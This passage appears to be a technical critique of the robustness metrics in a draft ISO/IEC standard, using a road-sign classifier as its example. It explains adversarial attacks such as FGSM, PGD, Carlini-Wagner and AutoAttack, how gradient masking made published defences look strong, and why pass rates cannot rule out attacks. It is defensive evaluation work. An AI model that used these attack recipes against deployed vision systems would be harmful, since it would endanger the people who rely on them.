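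Attacks can expose errors in the scores. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the score exceeded the size of a successful change on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the attack's target label, though usually by little. This happened on at most 4% of images for two other ImageNet networks. On one small CIFAR-10 network, changes averaging 0.262 produced the runner-up label, while the average score implied that changes up to 0.599 were safe.

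A sound method could never produce such a result. Goodfellow (2018) makes this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow also showed how to get a very high score without making the network more robust. Rounding every pixel to one of 255 levels before a fragile network receives it hardly alters the picture. But the output then changes only when a pixel moves from one level to the next, so practically every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore scores the network as if its output were constant, which gives it the highest possible score.

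A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps. The modified network satisfies the theory, and the ramps can be made narrow enough that the chance of sampling a point on one is as small as desired. He added that computer rounding can accidentally have the same effect, with no warning to the user.

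Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend CLEVER for designers who can see inside the network. Such a designer can run the image through the rounding step, then calculate the gradient as if that step were not there. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using two input transformations that hide gradients.

| Target label | No transformation | Fewer colour levels | JPEG compression |
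| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

Hiding the gradients no longer raised the CLEVER score. They also pointed out that CLEVER uses the network's raw outputs rather than probabilities, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients.

The reply deals with the staircase example, but the score can still fail without warning. Goodfellow had already accepted that users who know what is hiding the gradients may be able to correct for it, but an assessor who doesn't know sees only a good score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine published defences relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how much a model masks its gradients without designing a special attack, which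 might warn the assessor.

### SMART, the framework in the bibliography

For the Lipschitz method, the draft cites a 2022 paper by Xiong and Zhang instead of the CLEVER paper. The cited paper is about the SMART framework, which works quite differently, and it mentions CLEVER only for comparison. An assessor who followed the reference would calculate the wrong score.

SMART starts with attacks. The assessor mixes ordinary test images with adversarial examples and measures how well the classes separate, first using the correct labels (M₀) and then using the network's labels (M₁). Separability here means how much the distances between images in the same class differ from the distances between classes. The score is

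1 / (1 + e^−(2 − M₁/M₀)),

and a higher score is supposed to mean a more robust network.

The formula oddly gives a higher score to a network that assigns labels at random than to one that labels every image correctly. Random labels produce classes that do not separate, so M₁ is close to zero and the score is about 0.88. With correct labels, M₁ = M₀ and the score is 0.73.

SMART also saves no work. To calculate it, the assessor needs the attacked images, their correct labels and the network's predictions, which are enough to count the failures directly.

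### Curvature

The draft's curvature analysis assumes that realistic inputs lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels (the manifold assumption). The network maps this surface to a surface of outputs. ISO and IEC, following a 2024 method by Sekmen and Bilgin, reason that a simpler, less curved output surface makes the network less sensitive to changes in its inputs.

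A simple output surface is not enough, however, because a network that gives the same output for every image has the simplest possible surface and is useless. Curvature also depends on scale. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten changes no labels, but the surface becomes ten times larger and bends a tenth as sharply, just as a large circle bends less than a small one. Comparing two networks by curvature therefore requires a correction for scale. CLEVER needs no such correction, because the lead and the gradient both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

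Measuring the curvature is also hard. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) notes that it is rarely observable in realistic data, because nobody knows the process that produced the data or how many dimensions the surface has. The paper's estimates are accurate, but they need images that vary along a few known factors and fill a dense grid. With 20 values per factor, four factors require 160,000 images and eight require 25.6 billion. Photographs of road signs vary with distance, angle, light, weather, dirt and many other factors.

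Better evidence exists for the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's label changes. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. Because the same training produced both effects, the result does not show that a flatter boundary is necessarily further away, and even a perfectly flat boundary can lie close to an image.

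Curvature also varied little with network architecture, accuracy or random starting weights. It could help an assessor tell an adversarially trained network from an ordinary one, but it probably couldn't help them choose between two ordinary ones.

*Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2024) uses "curvature" in yet another sense, for a property of the connections inside the network. On MNIST digits, heavily used "bottleneck" connections occurred more often for inputs on which networks were less robust. This association is promising, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and the finding does not support the output-surface measure in the draft.

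### Confidence and dropout

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels:

H = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y).

If the road-sign classifier gives "stop" 99% and "give way" 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. At 60% and 40% it is 0.97 bits. The draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness.

Entropy can replace counted failures only if the network's output becomes uncertain before it becomes wrong. An attacker can avoid a high entropy score by continuing to alter the stop sign after its label has changed, until "speed limit 80" has a probability of 99%. The entropy is then 0.08 bits again, as it was for the correct answer, because the formula ignores which label has the high probability.

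Developers can also lower the entropy without improving the network. Multiplying the classifier's raw scores by ten turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into 98.3% and 1.7%, which cuts the entropy from 0.97 to 0.12 bits. The predicted labels don't change, so the same adversarial examples still fool the network.

Defensive distillation is a training method meant to protect networks against attack. Weng and colleagues explain that it pushes the output probabilities towards 0 and 1, giving them very low entropy, and that attackers can bypass it by using the network's raw scores instead. In the original CLEVER experiments, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. It needed changes only 3% larger than on the undefended network for MNIST, and 46% larger for CIFAR-10.

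A low-entropy target can even penalise good behaviour. When fog hides half a sign, a classifier's output should have high entropy, so that the car can slow down or hand control to the driver. Developers can use entropy as an alarm for such cases, but they then have to measure how many wrong answers the alarm catches.

Monte Carlo dropout is another test of confidence. The assessor runs the same photograph through the network many times, each time switching off a random selection of the network's elements, and measures how much the outputs vary. Under the draft, a network counts as robust if the variance is low for most inputs. The draft warns about the computing time, since 50 runs on each of 10,000 photographs add up to 500,000 runs.

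The method changes the network and leaves the photograph alone, so it indicates robustness only if both kinds of change have similar effects. Take the simplest case, one output that adds up pixels xᵢ multiplied by weights wᵢ. If the assessor drops each pixel with probability r and rescales the rest to keep the average unchanged, the variance is

r/(1 − r) · Σ (wᵢxᵢ)².

A black pixel (x = 0) adds nothing to this variance, however large its weight, but an attacker can brighten the pixel. The variance also depends on the assessor's settings. For the same network, raising r from 10% to 50% multiplies the variance by nine. If an adversarial example lies well inside the region for "speed limit 80", all 50 runs may give the same wrong label.

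The draft's reliability-engineering clause includes entropy and dropout variance, but neither is a violation probability, so an assessor cannot apply the clause's pass rule to them.

### Retraining the network

The draft's bootstrap and cross-validation examples require training new networks. Each bootstrap training set is as large as the original but contains repeats, so it includes about 63% of the original photographs. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five networks on four parts each, and tests each network on the part it wasn't trained on.

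Both methods show how much the results of a training procedure vary, which helps developers who must choose between two procedures or expect to retrain the classifier every month. But the networks they train are not the one installed in the car. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TS 4213 defines evaluation as comparing a model's predictions with the actual labels, and cross-validation makes that comparison for other models. A good average over five folds therefore cannot replace a test of the finished network.

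ISO and IEC also suggest that bootstrap results indicate robustness to changes in the data distribution, but resampling changes the distribution very little. If 2% of 50,000 training photographs show night scenes, about 95% of bootstrap sets will contain between 1.9% and 2.1% night scenes. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a network would work in a van that drives only at night. If the collection contains no snow, neither will any resampled set or fold, and all the new networks could agree closely yet perform poorly in snow.

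The draft is more careful about cross-validation. It describes the result as a rough estimate of how well performance holds up, and suggests using it to compare the average performance of algorithms. One variant, leave-one-out, trains a separate network for each photograph, using all the other photographs. With 50,000 photographs and an hour per network, training would take 5.7 years on one machine.

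### Can the scores at least rank networks?

The draft limits the Lipschitz and curvature scores to comparisons between networks, so nobody has to interpret their absolute values. A comparison is still misleading if the score ranks the networks incorrectly.

Experiments by Weng and colleagues allow a check on CLEVER. The table shows their averages for three ImageNet networks when the attack's target was a random wrong label.

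| Network | Change needed by the attack | CLEVER score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The attack had to change images most for ResNet-50, even though it has the lowest CLEVER score, and the two measures rank the networks in exactly opposite orders. Weng and colleagues also tested attacks targeting the runner-up label and the least likely label. Across all three targets, the two measures order a pair of networks the same way in four of nine comparisons, about as often as expected by chance.

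The CLEVER score and the attack results agree better on small networks. For the four MNIST and four CIFAR-10 networks, with the attack free to choose any wrong label, the order matches in nine of twelve pairs. One of the mismatches involves a defence called bounded ReLU, which limits the size of signals inside a network. On MNIST, it raised the CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833 but reduced the change the attack needed from 1.500 to 1.337, so a developer relying on the score would have adopted a defence that made the network easier to attack.

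The attack may be the less accurate measure in some of these cases, since a better attack might find smaller changes. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the attack's result can indicate this. The gap can equally mean that the score is too low, and a reader cannot tell which from the two values alone.

SMART gave adversarially trained networks higher scores than ordinary versions of the same networks, in line with both CLEVER and attack results. This is an easier test, because adversarial training makes such a large difference that a fairly crude score could detect it. Choosing between two competing products that were both trained in the ordinary way requires finer distinctions.

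CLEVER also took more computation than the Carlini–Wagner attack. It required 512,000 gradient calculations per image and target label, while Weng and colleagues ran the attack on ImageNet for 1,000 iterations. A successful attack gives the assessor an image that makes the network fail, which anyone can check by running the network once.

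## What does a test by attack establish?

A successful attack proves that the network can fail. If an attack finds nothing, either no harmful change exists within the allowed limits or the search was too weak to find one, and the assessor cannot tell which from the result alone.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the network. For images, researchers usually limit either the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ₂ distance). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps.

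A threat model should specify the attacker's knowledge just as precisely. In a white-box test, the attacker has access to the whole network, including its weights. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and see the scores or labels that come back. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can send it inputs. The paper also rejects limits on computing time, because one network is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one.

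Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation the threat model allows. For n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is the share for which

F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on the size of the change. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out, calculating this share exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Assessors run attacks instead.

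### Two gradient attacks by hand

Most attacks use the loss, L(x, y), a number that grows as the network does worse on image x with correct label y. Its gradient shows how each pixel affects it. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes as the more powerful variant, takes many smaller steps:

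xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.

A toy classifier has two inputs, the brightness of a red patch (x₁) and of a blue patch (x₂). It outputs "stop" when the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is positive. A photograph of a stop sign has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, so s = 0.3 and the label is right. Raising the loss means lowering s, so the attacker darkens the red patch and brightens the blue one. With ε = 0.1, one step of the fast gradient sign method gives (0.5, 0.6) and a score of 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the label is now wrong. A random change within the same limits would succeed only 8% of the time.

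Projected gradient descent with α = 0.04 moves first to (0.56, 0.54), where s = 0.10, and then to (0.52, 0.58), where s = −0.10. A third step would reach (0.48, 0.62), which is too far from the original, so Π would bring the point back to (0.50, 0.60).

For this classifier, a failed attack would prove robustness, because the score can fall by at most 5ε and the single step always lowers it by that much. With ε = 0.05, the score stays at 0.05 or above under any allowed attack. Real networks are not linear, although the 2014 paper argued that they are close enough for one step to work often. One network of the time misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way. Where a network is not linear, the gradient at the original image can point in a poor direction. Recalculating the gradient at every step helps, but the search can still get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the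 loss, even though a failure exists elsewhere in the allowed range.

### A fixed limit or the smallest change

An assessor can fix ε and count the errors, or look for the smallest change that makes the network fail on each image. The Carlini–Wagner attack takes the second approach. It maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖

and adjusts the weight λ until it has found the smallest successful change it can. The two kinds of result can rank networks differently, as this invented example shows.

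| Network | Smallest change needed | Average | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5/255 for every image | 5/255 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1/255 for half, 11/255 for the rest | 6/255 | 50% | 50% |

Network A is better at the lower limit, and B is better at the higher limit and on average. Publishing the smallest change found for every image avoids the problem, because a reader can then work out the accuracy at any limit. Each value is still only an upper bound on the true smallest change.

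The smallest change that fools a network is also easy to check against common sense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that compresses images of handwritten digits before classifying them. The defence's designers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could alter 55 pixels, although altering 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. The paper's attack needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the defended network, compared with 15 for a network with no defence.

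### An error that goes one way

Accuracy under attack can only be too high. An image that the attack breaks is certainly not robust, while an image that survives may fall to a better attack. For the inputs tested, therefore,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

where certified accuracy is the share of images for which a sound method has proved that no allowed change alters the correct label. Wang and colleagues likewise describe formal verification as supplying the lower limit and adversarial testing the upper one.

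Ordinary sampling error comes on top. Let q̂ be the measured failure rate under attack, q the rate at which the same attack would succeed over the whole test distribution, and r the rate at which some allowed change would succeed. Then

q̂ − r = (q̂ − q) + (q − r).

The first difference is sampling error, which can be positive or negative and shrinks as the assessor tests more images. The second comes from the weakness of the attack. It is always zero or negative, and testing more images does not shrink it.

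*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how much the second difference can matter. Croce and Hein attacked an ImageNet network on 1,000 photographs, with a limit of 4/255. The network labelled 63.4% of the photographs correctly without an attack, 46.8% under one attack that uses no gradients, and 27.6% under four attacks together. The usual 95% interval for the 46.8% figure runs from 43.7% to 49.9%. That interval is a fair estimate of how the network would do against the same single attack on other photographs, but even its lower end is at least 16 points above the network's robust accuracy on these photographs.

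A lower confidence bound on q is also a lower confidence bound on r, since r is at least as large as q. From the 27.6%, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that robust accuracy on such photographs is at most about 30%. That is enough to reject a network, but approving one requires an upper bound on r, which failed attacks cannot provide, however many photographs are tested.

### How weak attacks misled researchers

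Between 2018 and 2020, independent researchers repeatedly attacked defences that had looked strong in their designers' own tests. Their results are still the best evidence of how misleading a test with a weak attack can be.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) reports that seven of nine defences showed gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were useless to an attacker. It describes attacks that broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

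| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones, so most tiny changes have no effect and the gradient disappears. The attack ran the encoding normally but substituted a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. It handled random resizing by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training alone did much better, with 47% accuracy under attack. Adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust because the designers had trained it against a weak attack.

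*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also lists signs that should make an assessor suspicious:

- A single step succeeds more often than many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.
- With no limit at all, some images still survive.

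The last sign appeared in a defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined, a group of networks whose combined outputs work like an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy with a limit of 0.5. But an attacker who may move every pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common labels, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time, so the designers' attack had clearly failed. At a limit of 0.031, where they had reported 57% accuracy, a better attack reduced it to below 5%.

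By 2020, people who designed a defence nearly always tested it with attacks adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, twelve of them for images, using well-known techniques. Often the designers had stopped looking for better attacks too soon. The table shows how one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, performs as the attack improves, with the limit fixed at 0.01.

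| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| Designers' result | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different attack | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The designers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. These can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, but an attack that starts at a random point may have to cross the whole range, which is twice as far.

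### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no such tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third (FAB) searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth (Square Attack) tries random changes without using gradients.

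The two gradient versions use different losses. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose the raw scores are 9 for "stop", 2 for "give way" and 1 for "speed limit 50". If a developer multiplies them all by ten, no label changes, but the computer rounds the probability of "stop" to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss becomes zero, so it no longer gives the attack a direction in which to change the input. The alternative loss divides the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Multiplying the scores by ten doesn't change this ratio, since 70/80 equals 7/8.

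Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published defences. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for that one the difference was 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. Here are three of the networks, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Network with saturated probabilities | k-winners-take-all |
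| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Gradient, cross-entropy loss | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| Gradient, ratio loss | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| Smallest change (FAB) | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| No gradients (Square Attack) | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| All four | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Reported by the designers | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |

A different attack does best in each column. An assessor who had used only the cross-entropy version would have thought the middle network almost immune. The last column shows the second warning sign, since the gradient-free attack did better than the gradient-based ones.

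Even 18.5% may be far too high. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output change abruptly as the input changes. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network with the same defence by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, and its accuracy fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

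### RobustBench and the position in 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking built on AutoAttack. It assumes a white-box attacker and fixes the perturbation limits, for example 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further, the ranking shows the lower accuracy in a separate "best known" column. It also flags results that look unreliable.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench catalogue, which by then ran to 2024.

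| Test | Networks | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% under attack, up from 66.6% for the leading entry in March 2021. Under attack, it still misclassifies about one image in four. If the road-sign developers applied their 3% threshold to this kind of test, no network in the catalogue would come close to meeting it.

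Protection also reduces accuracy under normal conditions, a loss that neither accuracy figure shows. Bunzel compared the ImageNet networks with ordinary versions of the same architectures and found that the protected networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average when nobody was attacking. An assessor who measures only the drop from normal to attacked conditions will miss this loss, because the normal accuracy is already lower.

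The ranking is also easier to trust than a test of an arbitrary product. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation on each input, because no standard attack was reliable for them. A camera system that rounds or compresses images before classifying them could be excluded by these rules, and its AutoAttack score would then deserve much less confidence than the same score on the leaderboard.

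Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. That was before AI agents could read a defence's code, write an attack and debug it. A developer in 2026 should not assume that a weakness will stay hidden because few people have the skill or time to look for it.

### What the draft's clause leaves open

The draft Part 3's clause on adversarial robustness, with its error rate under a fixed maximum change, is only two sentences long. Besides the fast gradient sign method, it names projected gradient descent and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis", without explaining how such an analysis would produce a perturbation. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings.)

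The basic measure is sound, and RobustBench uses it too, but the choice of attack methods is weak. Tramèr and colleagues regard the fast gradient sign method as useful mainly for spotting gradient masking, since attacks with many steps should always do better. Naming projected gradient descent is not enough either, because the same ensemble scored 48% or 10% depending on the number and size of the steps. The clause contains no "shall" or "should", so a developer could run a weak single-step attack on each image and report the result as adversarial robustness.

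The ISO/IEC draft also requires documentation of the test data and of any algorithm that transformed them. An attack is such an algorithm, so a reader should at least learn which attack the developers ran. For a second laboratory to repeat the test, the record would have to specify the following.

| Setting | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the change | The distance measure, the limit and the brightness scale |
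| Steps | Their number and size, and evidence that further steps no longer lower accuracy |
| Restarts | The number of attempts per image and how each one starts |
| Loss | The formula, and whether the attack aims at particular wrong labels |
| Adaptation to defences | How the attack deals with rounding, compression, filtering or randomness in the product |
| Access | Whether the attacker has the weights, the scores or only the labels, and how many inputs they may send |
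| Random outputs | Whether one wrong answer counts as a failure, or only repeated ones |
| Counting | Whether images that the network misread before the attack are included |

The last row alone can change the reported failure rate. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 450 of those, the failure rate is 50% of the 900, or 55% of all images once the 100 original errors are included.

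Access to the network matters because the assessor has to attack each network afresh. Reusing a stored set of adversarial images would make the test perfectly repeatable, but those images exploit the weaknesses of the network they were made to fool. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks carried over from another network typically succeed less than half the time.

Adaptation is the hardest setting to standardise. Fixed settings give the same result in every laboratory but may miss a product's particular weakness. Finding that weakness takes judgement, which differs between assessors. As in the two columns of RobustBench, an assessor can report one figure from a fixed protocol such as AutoAttack and a second from the strongest adapted attack available, and keep the altered images from both. Another laboratory can then run the saved images through the network and count the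 same errors, even if it might not have thought of the same attack.

Both figures should be reported with a date. Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act does not expect complete protection, partly because attackers keep adapting, and that it ties the required level of protection to the state of the art. A better attack can therefore make last year's result inadequate even if the network has not changed.

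## Why can a high pass rate not rule out adversarial failures?

A pass rate measures how often a network fails on random cases, but an attacker needs only one failure within reach. Let E be the set of all inputs on which the network fails. The argument has three premises:

1. A confidence bound limits the probability of E under the test distribution.
2. An attacker chooses an input and does not draw it from that distribution.
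3. In high dimensions, a set with a tiny probability can lie close to almost every input.

A nonzero upper bound on P(E) therefore cannot rule out a failure near a given photograph. Even if an assessor shows that P(E) is below one in a million, the nearest failure to a photograph x may still be within the attacker's limit ε.

This conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The car image mentioned earlier, which fails only within a hundredth of a degree of rotation, is an example. The third premise adds that such failures need not be peculiar to a few photographs, since a failure set too small for any random test to find can put nearly every input at risk.

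### A flat boundary in 150,528 dimensions

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop" if the total is high enough. The weights are all the same size, but some are positive and some negative. The boundary between "stop" and the other label is flat.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attacker's budget is an ℓ₂ distance of 3.88, and the boundary lies 0.388 from a photograph of a stop sign, a tenth of the budget. The attacker can reach it by moving each of the image's 150,528 values by 0.001 in the harmful direction, because √150,528 × 0.001 = 0.388. If the image stores brightness in 255 steps, the attacker can get the same effect by changing about a quarter of the values by one step each, which nobody would notice.

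Now suppose the assessor adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every value. The typical length of this noise is √150,528 × 0.01, or 3.88, which equals the attacker's full budget. But only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer to it, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.01. To cross the boundary, it must reach 0.388, or about 39 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻³²⁹.

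The differences in the table come from the number of dimensions, because the boundary always lies at a tenth of the budget and the noise's length always equals the full budget.

| Values in the input | Deviation needed to cross | Probability that noise crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0 standard deviations | 16% |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 2.8 | 0.26% |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 5.5 | 1 in 67 million |
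| 150,528 | 38.8 | about 10⁻³²⁹ |

An assessor who tested a trillion noisy versions of the large image would see no failures and calculate an upper bound of three in a trillion on the failure rate. Although this bound would be correct, the attacker would still succeed every time.

The gap between the effects of random and adversarial input changes has been known for over a decade. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave an early theoretical account. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then proved that random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest successful attack to change the label of a linear classifier with d input values. For ImageNet networks, √d is about 400. The result also holds for curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

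They also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions. The theory predicts that this attacker needs a change √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. In tests on four image networks, the average was within 10% of the prediction, even when m was only 1% of d. In the example above, an attacker limited in this way would need a change of about 3.88, which just fits the budget. A change that is mostly random noise, with a small chosen part, can therefore be enough to cause a failure.

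### No errors in 20 million tests

In the linear example, the attacker uses images that the noise would practically never produce, but a random test can miss adversarial failures even when it samples from the right distribution. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this in an artificial task by restricting the attack to points that the random test could also have drawn.

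"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) tests a network that classifies points by which of two concentric spheres they are on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about one in 6.7 million. But an attack that moved only along the sphere found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

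The paper also studies a simpler network whose 500 coefficients show exactly whether it ever fails. The network learned a perfect solution when trained on an unlimited supply of points. With only one million training points, it got 325 coefficients wrong and had an estimated failure rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but it also made no errors on 20 million random points. An assessor could not tell the two trained networks apart by pass rate alone.

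For these spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If the failure rate on the inner sphere is μ, the average distance to the nearest failure is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For a failure rate of one in 10 million, this gives 0.23. No choice of network architecture can push the failures further away without also making them rarer.

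### Does this apply to photographs?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube that contains all possible images. Suppose the images in a class are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if spread evenly over the cube, and the classifier gives that label to at most half the cube. The share of the class that the classifier mislabels, or that lies within ℓ₂ distance ε of another label, is then at least

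1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.97%, even though a distance of 1 is small compared with the 388 between opposite corners of the cube for a 224 by 224 image. But U = 1 describes images of pure static. If each brightness value in a class covered only half its range, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the guarantee would apply only from a distance of about 129. Real photographs are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

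Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST digits to 3,136 pixels, about as many values as in a CIFAR-10 image. Attacks still succeeded much more often on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also objects that arguments of this kind fail if all natural images lie far from the boundary. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

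*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny volume. For example, if images with 150,528 values each are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier withstands changes of up to 0.1 on all but a small share of them, then nearly all of at least one class must fit into about 10⁻⁶⁵³⁷ of the space that the classifier assigns to that class. People recognise photographs reliably despite small changes, which suggests that natural images are this concentrated.

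Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could concentrate in the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes concentrate in regions that stay separate when each is widened by twice the attacker's limit. Their proof gives no general method for building one.

The clause on separability metrics in ISO/IEC's draft Part 3 cites this paper as evidence of a link between data separability and "robustness of a model". The paper's theorems concern the data and show when some robust classifier exists. They don't show whether the developers' network is one, which is what the assessor needs to know. Well-separated photographs of "stop" and "give way" signs would make a robust network possible, but the network in the car could still have a decision boundary very close to those photographs.

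These results therefore rule out the strong version of the third premise, that failures must lie near every input regardless of the data. The argument requires only the weaker version, that failures can lie near every input, and the spheres are an example.

### What failures in noise reveal

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that random and adversarial failures are closely linked, so a noise test provides information about attacks. Their argument is a serious challenge to separating the two kinds of test.

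Part of their case is a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and let μ be the probability that the noisy image makes the network fail. For any failure set E and any distance r,

P(a noisy image lies within r of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

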